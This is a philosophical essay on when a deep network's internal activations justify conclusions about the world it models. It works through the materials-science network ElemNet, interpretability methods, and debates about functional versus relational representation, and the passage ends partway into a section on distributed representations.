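# When a neural network's internal transformations can be read as explanations of the world

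## The inference from a network's internals to the world

A deep neural network is a computer program with many adjustable parameters. A training procedure tunes them on examples until the program can predict one quantity from others, such as the shape of a protein from its sequence or the energy of a crystal from its ingredients. These networks often predict well with no theory of the subject built into them. Their success has encouraged researchers to look for patterns in a trained network's intermediate calculations and conclude that the system the data describe has a corresponding feature or mechanism. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that researchers need separate grounds for this conclusion.

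### ElemNet

One of Duede's examples is *ElemNet* (Jha, Ward and colleagues, 2018), a materials science network trained to predict a compound's formation enthalpy, the energy that the compound absorbs or releases in forming from its pure elements. The input is a list of 86 numbers, one for each element in the data, giving that element's share of the compound. For lithium oxide, Li₂O, the entry for lithium is two thirds, the entry for oxygen is one third and everything else is zero. The list contains nothing about atomic size, electric charge or the periodic table. ElemNet is old by the standards of its field, but its simplicity makes it useful here. Models on the current Matbench Discovery benchmark, such as the one in *MatRIS* (2026), work with whole crystal structures and have to optimise the geometry of about 256,000 of them.

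The training data came from the Open Quantum Materials Database, whose enthalpies are calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, rather than measured in a laboratory. After cleaning, the set held 256,622 compounds. Jha and colleagues tested the network on tenths of the data that they had kept out of training. Its average error was 0.050 electronvolts per atom, against an average spread in the data of 0.550. Their best conventional model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), had an error of 0.071 with 145 physical attributes chosen by experts, and 0.157 with only the composition.

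In a harder test, they removed all 561 compounds containing both titanium and oxygen, retrained the network, and tested it on the removed compounds. The error rose to 0.138, but the random forest with physical attributes did worse, at 0.198. So something in the trained network carries over to a pair of elements that never occurred together in training.

To find out what the network had learned, Jha and colleagues fed it chosen inputs and recorded the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They compressed these to the two directions of greatest variation and plotted them for layers 1, 2 and 8. In layer 1, elements from the same column of the periodic table sat together, and the alkali metals lined up in the order of their rows. This grouping was weaker in layer 2 and almost gone by layer 8. Compounds also clustered by the columns of their elements in layer 1, but in layer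 2 compounds like lithium chloride moved towards compounds like calcium sulphide. The two kinds have no column in common, but the positive and negative charges cancel in both. By layer 8 this grouping had many exceptions, such as barium sulphide, which was far from calcium sulphide. Jha and colleagues concluded that the activations demonstrate "the power of deep learning networks to learn essential domain knowledge".

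### What the layers do

The network is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input:

f(x) = t_L(… t_2(t_1(x)) …)

Here x is the input, L is the number of layers (17 in ElemNet), and each t is one layer. A typical layer multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W_k, adds a constant to each result (the vector b_k), and applies a fixed nonlinear function g: t_k(a) = g(W_k a + b_k). In ElemNet, g replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The final layer doesn't apply g. The first layer turns 86 numbers into 1,024, and the last outputs one number, the predicted enthalpy. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

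Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where y_i is the correct answer for example i and ℓ measures how far the prediction f(x_i) is from it. Backpropagation computes how that average would change with each weight, and training then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. These steps repeat many times. Because the error measures only the final output, training doesn't require a hidden layer to resemble anything in chemistry, although a layer may come to do so if that lowers the error.

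The *target system* is the part of the world that the training data describe and that the scientist wants to explain. For ElemNet, that is inorganic compounds and their energies, although the data give those energies only as DFT computes them. In *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020) put the typical gap between DFT and experiment at 0.1 to 0.2 electronvolts per atom, which is larger than ElemNet's gap from DFT. A *learned transformation* is an operation that the trained hidden layers perform on the data. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a "representation". Duede avoids that word because it also means something that stands for a thing in the world, and whether the hidden layers do that is in dispute.

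The formula takes some of the mystery out of the layer 1 plot. The input for a pure element has a one in that element's place and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by W_1 simply picks out one column of weights. Sodium and potassium sit close together because training gave them similar columns, which is what one would expect if replacing one with the other has similar effects on enthalpy across the database. (Pure elements were not even in the training set. Jha and colleagues had removed them, since their formation enthalpy is zero by definition.)

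This kind of pattern doesn't require a deep network. *Learning simple heuristic rules for classifying materials based on chemical composition* (2025) describes a model that sorts compounds into metals and non-metals using one learned number per element. Like ElemNet, it has no periodic table built in, yet in 13 of the 17 columns that occur in its data, all the elements in the column have numbers with the same sign. This makes it more likely that ElemNet's grouping reflects a regularity in the compounds rather than a quirk of one network. But it also makes the grouping weak evidence that deep learning has special powers or that successive layers build up chemical concepts.

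### Reading the model and reading the world

A *model-directed interpretation* is an account of how the network reaches its outputs, such as "Layer 1 responds similarly to sodium and potassium." A *world-directed interpretation* is a claim about the target system that someone draws from the network's learned transformations, such as that sodium and potassium behave alike in compounds. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) make nearly the same distinction, between auditing a model and using it for scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against a standard, while a scientist who wants to learn from the model lacks that standard and so has to trust it. They complain that much interpretability research confuses the two.

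The ElemNet paper moves from claims about the model to claims about the world in about a page. Its descriptions of the plots are about the model. It then proposes that later layers capture "interactions between elements", which could mean how the network combines its inputs or how atoms bond. In the closing sentence, it says the network has learned "domain knowledge", which here means knowledge of chemistry.

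Duede cites this passage as a case where a model-directed aim shifts to a world-directed one. His point holds because the closing sentence is unhedged, but he is a little hard on the passage as a whole. Jha and colleagues present their account of the layers as one possible explanation and admit that the grouping by charge balance is imperfect. Duede's quotation omits both qualifications.

The slip did no harm here, because chemists have had the periodic table since the nineteenth century. Jha and colleagues say they used their own knowledge of materials science to infer what the network was learning. They recognised the pattern, and no belief about compounds depended on it. In a later paper from the same group, *XElemNet*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) fitted a decision tree to a retrained ElemNet's predictions for 69,445 two-element compositions. They ranked the elements by their importance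 to the tree and found that the ranking agreed with chemical properties such as reactivity and electronegativity. The tree approximates ElemNet, and the chemical knowledge again came from outside the network. The difficulty starts when a scientist finds a pattern that matches nothing already known and wants to count it as a discovery.

### Five steps

Inferring an explanation of something in the world from a plot of activations requires five claims, each of which can be true while the next is false.

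| Step | The claim | What it would require for ElemNet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A pattern is recoverable from the activations. | Elements group by periodic-table column in the full activations of layer 1, and more clearly than in an untrained network. |
| Use | The output depends on the pattern. | Disturbing the grouping, and nothing else in the layer, changes the predicted enthalpies. |
| Content | The pattern stands for a feature of the target system. | There is a reason to say that the activations stand for an element's chemical group, and not just for its typical effect on enthalpy in this database. |
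| Truth | The target system has that feature. | Evidence from outside the network confirms that elements fall into such groups. |
| Explanation | The feature accounts for the outcome. | An element's group, or the electron structure behind it, accounts for why its compounds have the enthalpies they do. |

The plots are evidence for detection, judged by eye and in two dimensions. The evidence for truth comes from long-established chemistry. The hidden layers provide no direct evidence for use or content, the steps that would connect the network to the chemistry.

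Finding a charge-balance pattern in a network's layers does not show that its output depends on that pattern. If the output depended heavily on it, the network's predictions should respect the charges that atoms normally take. When Jha and colleagues screened about 450 million hypothetical compositions for stable compounds, the three-element candidates mostly had realistic charge balance. But the candidates also included KF₆ and NaF₈, which the team call unlikely given the known charges of the atoms. At least for fluorine-rich compositions, then, whatever the layers hold about charge balance did not govern the output.

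Evidence also suggests that a model can predict formation enthalpies accurately but stability poorly. A compound is stable when no competing combination of compounds made from the same elements has a lower energy, and the energy differences that decide this are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than formation enthalpies. Bartel and colleagues retrained ElemNet and five other composition-only models on a different database, leaving out one family of lithium-manganese oxides, and then used the models to search that family for stable compounds. The database listed nine of the 13,659 candidates as stable. ElemNet classified 556 as stable, including only two of those nine. Bartel and colleagues suggest that such models learn clusters of materials with similar formation enthalpies and mostly fail to tell stable from unstable within a cluster. This description is much more modest than "domain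 knowledge", and it fits the plots just as well.

### Tools for finding patterns

Researchers now have more refined tools than a two-dimensional plot. Many belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what can be inferred from each tool.

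A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the variable is recoverable, which establishes only detection. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical or other linguistic properties their training task did not need. Even detection needs a control. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) probes networks that compute energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Some material properties were strongly decodable from untrained networks with random weights. Others, such as whether a material is a metal, became much more decodable with training, especially in deeper layers. In the same study, element identity dominated the early layers and faded with depth, much as in ElemNet.

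A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers use it because single units are often hard to label. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. The features tend to be easier to interpret, but two autoencoders trained from different random starting points can produce different ones. The method is still a form of detection, though with a better list of candidates, because a person supplies the label and a label that seems to fit is not enough to establish a feature's content.

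*Saliency maps* mark the parts of an input to which the network is most sensitive. In Duede's version, the score for an input x_j is the gradient ∂ℓ/∂x_j, the rate at which the error changes as that input changes. The score partly shows what the network uses, since it reflects what the output depends on, but it covers only small changes around one example. It is also limited to inputs unless the researcher applies the method to a hidden layer. Hu and colleagues warn that the maps can look compelling while having little to do with the computation.

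An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal state to see how the output changes. A researcher can delete the state, replace it with the one from another input, or push it in a chosen direction. Of the four tools, intervention gives the best evidence that the network uses a state, though the rest of the network can partly compensate for a deletion and hide the effect. Even a large effect doesn't show what the state was doing. Interventions that distinguish between rival accounts of the state's role can provide evidence about what it represents, but the role they identify is inside the network.

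None of the four establishes truth or explanation, because none examines the target system. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that a network may predict well by a computation unlike the process that generated its data, so a mechanism found inside it is at first only a hypothesis about the world. Testing that hypothesis requires new data or an experiment. Jha and colleagues checked some of ElemNet's predictions in this way. DFT calculations found the proposed compound NaY₂F₇ to be stable, and a literature search showed that chemists had already made it. These results confirmed the network's output, and would have done so whatever its hidden layers contained.

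## What it means for an internal state to represent something

Philosophers of science usually reserve the word "representation" for things like maps and equations, which are about something and can be wrong about it. Duede argues that discussions of deep learning conflate this sense with a looser one common in machine learning. The difference matters most when a scientist infers that a pattern stands for a feature of the target system because the network uses it.

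### Functional and relational representation

A *functional representation* is an internal state that carries information and affects what the system does. A *relational representation* is a model, or part of one, that stands for a target and can be more or less faithful to it.

A toy case shows how a state can be functional without being relational. Suppose a taxi company charges 3 dollars a mile plus 1 dollar a minute, and a small network has learned to predict fares from records of past trips. Its hidden layer has two units, h_1 and h_2:

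h_1 = miles + minutes

h_2 = miles − minutes

fare = 2h_1 + h_2

Multiplying this out gives 3 × miles + minutes, so the network is always right. For a trip of 5 miles and 15 minutes, h_1 is 20, h_2 is −10 and the fare is 30 dollars. The unit h_2 is a functional representation because it carries information about the trip and setting it to zero would raise the predicted fare to 40 dollars. But miles minus minutes isn't a feature of the trip or of the tariff, so there is nothing for h_2 to be faithful to. (If h_2 stood for "miles minus minutes" just because it computes that, every state would trivially stand for whatever it computes.) The network as a whole does have a target, the company's tariff, and would be a worse model of it if its fares were wrong.

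### From regression to lattice gas

Duede places models on a scale according to how many of their parts have a meaning in terms of the target. A *fine-grained model* is one where most parts do, and his example is a linear regression. Freiesleben and colleagues fit one to the grades of Portuguese school students, which run from 0 to 20:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a student who is average in Portuguese. The coefficient, 0.77, is the number of extra maths points that go with one extra point in Portuguese. A coefficient can have a meaning and still have the wrong value. The 95% confidence interval here runs from 0.63 to 0.91, and it assumes a linear relationship and normally distributed errors.

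A model can be fine-grained without being small. A regression with thousands of terms is too big for anyone to take in, but each of its coefficients still has its own interpretable role, as Kieval points out in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*.

A *highly idealised model* has a target, but most of its parts don't stand for anything in that target. Duede's example is a lattice gas, a simulation of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a regular grid. At each tick, every particle moves one step in its current direction. Particles that meet at a point scatter by fixed rules that preserve their number and total momentum. No particle stands for a molecule, since molecules don't all travel at one speed in a few directions. Yet the density and velocity, averaged over large patches of the grid, change much as they do in a real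 fluid.

Some parts of the lattice gas have meaning below the level of the whole simulation. Its rules conserve mass and momentum, as real fluids do, and the simulation fails without those rules. The shape of the grid also matters, because the averaged flow wrongly depends on direction on a square grid, and a hexagonal grid largely fixes this. Physicists know which parts matter because they can derive the approximate fluid equations from the rules. Nobody has a derivation like that for ElemNet, which predicts formation enthalpy. The evidence that it tracks its target is its accuracy on compounds kept out of training.

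Duede originally concluded that deep networks do represent their targets relationally, but as highly idealised models. In his 2025 revision, he says more cautiously that there is in general no good reason to believe that a network's representation of its target breaks down into stable, local parts with meanings of their own. Because this claim is about missing evidence, it allows that someone might find such parts in a particular network.

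### Networks as toy models

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also compares networks to highly idealised models, but to answer a different worry. If a model must resemble its target to represent it, deep networks seem too unlike their targets to qualify. Sullivan replies that the same would be true of toy models, the very simple models that scientists use all the time.

Sullivan's main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Counters on a checkerboard move whenever too few of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the board ends up segregated even when each counter has only a mild preference. The model has free moves and no institutional racism, unlike any real city. Sullivan adopts James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target when there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target. Segregation is inevitable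 on the board, but the key translates this into the weaker claim that a city is susceptible to segregation where its residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race.

Sullivan thinks the translation will probably take two steps for a network. Her example is a classifier that detects melanoma in photographs. First, an interpretability method turns the network's weights into features a person can understand, such as differences in pigmentation. The second step turns these features into a claim about skin, that these differences can indicate melanoma. The low-level internals needn't represent anything. When little outside evidence connects the model to its target, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty, the model shows only how something could happen.

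The comparison is weak in one respect, because Schelling decided what the counters and squares stood for before he moved any of them, whereas nobody assigns meanings to hidden units before training. Kieval makes a similar objection. Scientists who use toy models divide them into parts and treat those parts as standing for features of the target, but Kieval finds no such practice with deep networks. He concludes that, under any theory that grounds representation in such mappings, these networks do not represent their targets.

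That seems right about hidden layers but too strong about whole networks. Chemists agree on what ElemNet's inputs (each element's share of the compound) and output (a formation enthalpy) represent, so a claim about the whole function needs no further mapping. For a claim about layer 1, someone has to find a mapping after training and then defend it.

### Questioning the whole function

Freiesleben and colleagues base a method of inference on this difference. They call a model *elementwise representational* if all its variables, relations and parameters represent something in the phenomenon. The grades regression meets this definition. A neural network generally doesn't, because nothing in training requires each element to represent something, and some training methods discourage it. A model is *holistically representational* if only the model as a whole represents aspects of the phenomenon.

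One proposal for holistic models is to start from a question about the world and use the whole fitted function to answer it. A *property descriptor* is a calculation that takes a model as its input and returns an answer to the question. It must give the correct answer when applied to the best possible predictor, and a small change in the model must produce only a small change in the answer. The descriptor will then give an answer close to the truth when applied to a model close to the best predictor.

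For the same students, replacing the regression with a small neural network that uses all the available attributes, such as age and parents' education, cuts the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9. But the network's weights don't show how maths grades are related to Portuguese grades. The quantity of interest is E[Y | X_p = p], the average maths grade among students whose Portuguese grade is p. Here Y is the maths grade, X is all of a student's attributes and X_p is the Portuguese grade.

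For a network trained on squared error, the best possible predictor is m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average maths grade among students who share all the attributes x. Averaging m over the students with Portuguese grade p removes the other attributes:

E[Y | X_p = p] = E[m(X) | X_p = p]

Nobody has m, so the trained network m̂ takes its place, and an average over the n_p students in the data with that grade replaces the expectation:

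estimate(p) = (1/n_p) Σ m̂(x_i)

Because grading is noisy, Freiesleben and colleagues add copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points before averaging. In the resulting curve, maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17.

The estimate has two kinds of error. *Model error* comes from using m̂ in place of m, and *estimation error* comes from using a finite set of students. Most of the uncertainty here is model error. The confidence bands are narrow between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where the true value could be far from the curve. Constructing bands that cover both errors also requires assuming that the training method would find the best predictor on average over many training sets. The team admit that this is a strong assumption that nobody can test.

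A conditional mean is easy to misread. If 5-mile taxi trips take 15 minutes on average and cost 30 dollars, and 6-mile trips take 18 minutes and cost 36 dollars, the conditional mean fare rises by 6 dollars for the extra mile, although the tariff charges only 3 dollars per mile. The 6 dollars is the correct difference in average fare between the shorter and longer trips, but it includes the charge for the 3 extra minutes.

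A *partial dependence* calculation would give 3 dollars. It sets every trip in the data to 5 miles, leaves the minutes unchanged, and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 6 miles and takes the difference. Some of the resulting trips are impossible, such as 6 miles in two minutes. The taxi network still predicts their fares correctly because it has learned the exact tariff, but a real network's predictions for such trips may be worthless because no data constrained them.

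A plain regression on miles and minutes would give the same results in both calculations, because it computes the same function as the taxi network. Property descriptors ignore the hidden layers. This makes them a sound way to learn about associations in the data, with an error one can at least partly estimate, but they can't support a claim that a pattern in layer 1 is a discovery about chemistry. In the grades example, one could average the students' actual maths grades without using the network, and Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim that the example needs machine learning.

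They are pessimistic about the hidden layers themselves and call the analysis of single model elements "a hopeless enterprise". Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and changing a unit often doesn't affect the prediction in the way its label would suggest. But a layer can contain a meaningful quantity that no single unit contains. In the taxi network, half the difference between the units, (h_1 − h_2)/2, is exactly the number of minutes. Whether such a pattern counts as a representation depends on the criteria.

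### Information, use and the possibility of error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a neural network's inputs. Harding's examples come from language models, but she intends the criteria to apply to neural networks broadly.

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
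- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to be wrong about the property for some input.

*Mutual information*, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), measures how much information the activations h carry about a property Z. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. Harding tests for this information with a probe. If a probe can predict Z from h on new inputs, the mutual information can't be small.

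To test for use, the researcher removes the information about Z, leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a language model has to choose the verb after "the man with the children". If a layer represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the probabilities of "is" and "are" closer together. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence of use, even if it made the model's predictions worse, since both verbs are singular.

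To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes an input that the network gets wrong and moves the activations towards the true value of Z. If the output improves in the expected way, the original state misrepresented Z. Harding imagines the language model BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may have treated "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting that property in the activations should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a small network that judges whether things are the same. It reports a case where the network represents two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong answer.

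Suppose the taxi network has a third unit, h_3, that equals the hour of pickup and has zero weight in the fare calculation. A probe recovers the hour perfectly, so h_3 passes the information criterion. Erasing it changes no predicted fare, so it fails the use test, and correcting it can't improve a prediction either. By Harding's criteria, h_3 does not represent the hour for the task of predicting fares. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that high mutual information with a variable is not enough for representing it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Drivers don't use that information to find their way.

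The number of minutes passes all three tests, although no single unit holds it. A probe can recover it from h_1 and h_2. Replacing it with the average for all trips, while keeping the miles fixed, makes each fare wrong by a dollar for every minute the trip differs from that average. The encoded number can also be wrong. Suppose a fault makes a 15-minute, 5-mile trip register as 17 minutes, so that h_1 is 22, h_2 is −12 and the fare is 32 dollars. Changing h_1 back to 20 and h_2 back to −10 restores the correct fare of 30 dollars.

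The requirement to leave everything else unchanged is the hardest to meet in practice. If traffic is slow at rush hour, trips of a given length take longer, so a probe could also partly predict the hour from h_1 and h_2. Erasing whatever predicts the hour would then damage the information about minutes too, making the predicted fares less accurate. A careless experimenter would conclude that the network uses the hour. To guard against this, Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions barely change. Nobody can do this for every property, so she suggests covering those in plausible rival explanations. Where no intervention can separate two properties, she allows that there may be no fact about which of them the pattern represents.

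Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but drops the requirement that a state be able to misrepresent. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map upside down will get lost, so bad output alone doesn't show that a representation is inaccurate. But a scientist who wants to learn about the target from a state needs to be able to ask whether the state is right, which only makes sense if the state could be wrong.

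Harding's tests are stricter than the functional definition because they add a standard of correctness. They are still not enough for scientific discovery, because the researcher must already have the property in mind and know its true value for each input to train the probe and correct the activations. Nobody can label compounds with a chemical property that no one has thought of yet, the way grammarians can label nouns and verbs. Harding also fixes the network's task in advance, so she can set aside the question of how a state comes to be about the world and not just the input.

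### When a state works because it matches the world

One objection is that functional and relational representation are not really separate. A street map gets drivers to their destinations because the streets are laid out as the map shows them, and a network's internal states might likewise be useful because they are faithful to the world. Nicholas Shea, whose theory both Harding and Yetman draw on, counts a component as representing a property when the information it carries helps explain how the system performs a task that it has learned or evolved to do. Fred Dretske had earlier tried to explain representation in terms of information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* calls his work the most sustained attempt to close the gap between information and representation, but finds a difficulty in his account of how a system acquires representations by learning.

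The objection is right about some states. The taxi network gets its fares right because a pattern in its hidden layer matches the minutes a trip takes, and the company charges for minutes. Any full explanation of why that pattern works has to mention the trip. So a state can be both functional and relational. This also gives the content step a rule that the functional definition alone lacks, which is that we assign to the state whatever feature it has to match for the network to succeed.

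Applying the rule, though, requires already knowing something about the target. "The pattern works because it matches the minutes" is an explanation only if the company charges for minutes, and the evidence for that is the company's tariff. A scientist studying an unfamiliar pattern in an unfamiliar system has no such evidence. The network's success shows that something in it matches something in the data, but it doesn't identify either one.

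Success at a task is also evidence only for the accuracy of the parts of a representation that the task tests. Yetman describes a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong. Someone who drives only on highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Even a representation that matches the world perfectly may not help people understand it. Kieval notes that a network can use information about a target feature without giving researchers a representation they can reason with themselves.

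The rule wouldn't determine what ElemNet's first layer represents either, even if interventions showed that the predictions depend on how the layer groups the elements. A match between this grouping and the elements' chemical groups would explain the network's accuracy, but so would a match with the elements' typical effects on enthalpy in the database.

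## The argument that the inference is unjustified by default

Duede allows that a network like ElemNet, which predicts formation enthalpies, might have a piece of chemistry somewhere in its hidden layers. His complaint is that good predictions and a suggestive plot don't give anyone a reason to think so. The argument has six steps:

1. A trained network's inputs and outputs stand for features of a target system, so the network as a whole represents something about that system.
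2. Nobody can tell by inspecting the weights and activations whether the parts in between also stand for features of the target.
3. No indirect consideration, such as the network's layered design, shows in general that they do.
4. So, in general, there is no good reason to believe that they do.
5. A world-directed interpretation of a hidden part needs such a reason, and the belief that the network is a fine-grained model can't supply it.
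6. So a world-directed interpretation is unjustified unless someone has a reason of another kind.

Step 5 contains the independence requirement. Suppose a chemist finds an unfamiliar grouping of elements in ElemNet's fifth layer and announces a new chemical family. A colleague asks why a grouping in a network should correspond to one in nature. She answers that the network must have learned chemistry, or it couldn't predict enthalpies. But her answer assumes that the network stores what it learned in parts that each represent something chemical, which is what her colleague questioned. She needs a reason that someone who doubts this assumption could accept, such as an experiment on the compounds.

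Step 4 follows the wording of the paper's 2025 revision. In 2023, Duede drew the stronger conclusion that deep networks are highly idealised models. Steps 2 and 3 can't support that conclusion, because failing to find a reason to believe something is different from finding a reason to disbelieve it. The revision mostly fixes this problem. But in its abstract, Duede goes from having no good reason to believe in such parts to claiming that the networks' capacity to represent is "largely global", which would need separate evidence.

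### Reading meanings off the network

Few people would dispute that ElemNet as a whole represents something. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) divides philosophical accounts of scientific representation into substantive and deflationary ones. A substantive account names an objective property or relation that explains why people can learn about a target by studying the model. Most substantive accounts now give a prominent role to the model's users, whose judgement helps determine what it represents. On such an account, ElemNet represents formation enthalpies because chemists use its output as a formation enthalpy.

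The same account makes it almost too easy for a hidden unit to represent something. A chemist could decide to use one unit in layer 2 as an indicator of charge balance, and the unit would then represent charge balance, though perhaps very badly. Someone who holds this view therefore doesn't have to give a reason for thinking that a part represents something. But they still need a reason for thinking that it represents its target accurately, and the user's decision can't provide one.

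The premise about opacity is that we don't know what a network's weights mean, even though we can inspect them. Anyone with the trained ElemNet model can print all 88,064 weights in its first layer, but there is no list of meanings to print with them, because nobody chose the weights to mean anything. A chemist can see that sodium and potassium have similar weights in that layer, but not what the similarity stands for.

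A forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, replies that hand-built models are no more interpretable than neural networks. If you remove the label from a node labelled "tree" in a hand-built model, working out what the node corresponds to in the world is the same problem as working it out for a neuron. Putting the label back doesn't help, because the label plays no part in the calculation and nobody has checked that the node reliably tracks trees.

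This is a good argument against treating labels as evidence. But people can learn from the label what the node is supposed to track, and then test it against some trees. Neurons don't come with such labels. Even if the reply succeeds completely, it means that hand-built models need more checking, which doesn't make a network's hidden layers any safer to read.

### Arguments from composition

Image networks are often described as a hierarchy in which the early layers pick out colours and textures, the middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the last layers combine those into cats and dogs. If this is right, most parts of the network have a meaning, and the network is a fine-grained model after all. Duede finds three defences of this view insufficient: an analogy with the visual cortex, the evidence of saliency maps, and the fact that a network is a composition of functions.

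Some evidence supports the analogy with the visual cortex. Neurons in the early visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and neurons in later areas respond to complex things such as faces. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, often develop edge filters in their first layer when trained on photographs. This similarity doesn't by itself show that their later layers do what the later areas of the cortex do.

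Researchers often test this with representational similarity analysis. They show the same images to a network and to a person or an animal, and measure how different the activity is for each pair of images. If the pairs that produce the most different activity in a network layer also do so in a brain area, the two get a high similarity score. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that this method is not enough to determine whether a network is the mechanism that produces object recognition.

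The taxi network from the previous section makes it easy to see how two systems can match in this way and still have different parts. It has the units h_1 = miles + minutes and h_2 = miles − minutes. Compare it with a second network that has one unit for miles and one for minutes. If two trips differ by a miles and b minutes, the squared distance between their activations is a² + b² in the second network. In the taxi network it is:

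(a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²)

Every distance is larger by a factor of √2, so the similarity score is perfect. Yet in one network each unit stands for a feature of the trip, and in the other neither unit does. A high score is therefore evidence that two layers hold similar information, but very weak evidence that their parts have the same meanings.

The analogy also applies only narrowly. A photograph has a spatial layout, and convolutional networks are built to exploit it, roughly as the visual cortex does. ElemNet's input is a list of element proportions in no meaningful order, and no part of the brain is known to process anything like it. So the analogy gives a modest reason to expect edge detectors in the first layer of an image network, but no reason to expect ElemNet to represent chemistry.

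A saliency map shows where in an image a unit is sensitive, but not which feature it detects. If the map highlights the eyes in every picture, the unit may be detecting eyes, but it may also be responding to a dark circle on a lighter background, or to anything usually found in the middle of a face. Someone who calls it an eye detector from the map alone already expects it to stand for a part of an animal. Using the map to support the hierarchy story is therefore circular, and Duede seems right to reject that use of it. A researcher can do better by testing the unit on pictures of buttons, wheels and closed eyes, but the evidence then comes from the experiment that separates these possibilities, and the map only suggests which ones to test.

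The argument from function composition starts from the fact that a network's layers together make up the whole function, which represents the target. It can therefore seem that each layer must contribute its own piece of the representation.

A painter copying a portrait from a photograph draws a grid over the canvas, covers it with a grey ground, blocks in the shadows and then adds the colour. Each stage starts from the result of the one before. The photograph and the finished painting both represent the sitter. Some intermediate marks, such as the shadow under the nose, also stand for something in the sitter's face. The grid lines and the grey ground don't, though the painting might have come out worse without them. Someone who knows only that the painter worked in stages can't tell which marks stand for something.

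The argument mixes up two kinds of composition. The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words, but that principle applies only when the parts already have meanings. Functions can be composed as long as each one accepts the previous one's output. The taxi network is a composition of two layers, and neither of the units between them has a meaning in terms of the trip. Duede's argument fully succeeds on this point.

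### Buckner's reply

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has a better argument for meaningful layers, because it depends on what the layers do and not just how many there are. It comes from an old puzzle about abstraction. John Locke thought that people get the general idea of a triangle from experience of particular triangles. But every triangle anyone has seen has particular angles, so it's hard to see how an idea that covers all triangles could come from experience. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner places deep learning in the long dispute between empiricists, who think knowledge comes from sensory experience, and nativists, who think the mind has an innate theory of the world's basic structure.

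He proposes that convolutional networks perform *transformational abstraction*. They repeatedly transform an image into formats that are less and less affected by *nuisance variation*, meaning differences in position, size, pose and lighting that don't change what the object is.

The mechanism has three parts. A filter responds to a small pattern, such as a vertical edge, wherever it occurs. A nonlinear function then sets weak or negative responses to zero. Finally, max-pooling takes the largest response from a group of neighbouring positions. Suppose the edge filter gives the responses (0, 0, 9, 0) at four positions, and the edge then moves one place to the left, giving (0, 9, 0, 0). The largest response is 9 both times, so the next layer receives a signal that this area contains a strong vertical edge, but not the edge's exact position. After many rounds of these steps, the network can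 give similar responses to very different pictures of the same kind of object.

Buckner's argument answers the premise that no indirect consideration supports meaningful parts. The architecture and the way photographs vary give him reason to expect the intermediate states to preserve something useful about the objects, and this reason doesn't presuppose that the network is a fine-grained model.

But knowing that a layer ignores position and lighting leaves open what it preserves. It could be tracking the shape of a cat, the texture of its fur, or something that no person has a word for. Many standard image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and they tend to label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as "elephant". Such a classifier ignores nuisance variation, but anyone who inferred from this that it had the general idea of a cat's shape would be wrong.

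The reply also depends on the kind of network. ElemNet has no filters or pooling, and nobody has shown that the differences its layers discard are irrelevant to chemistry in the way that lighting is irrelevant to identifying an object. So Buckner's argument works best as an example of what Duede asks for. It gives us more reason to read one class of hidden states as explanations, in a domain where people already know which variation is irrelevant, but it doesn't refute the general premise.

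### Arguments from distribution

One could object that all these problems come from looking at single units. Hinton (1986) described *distributed representations*, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. On this view, it is normal for a unit to respond to both cat heads and car bodies, and its mixed responses are not evidence that the network lacks detailed knowledge of its target.

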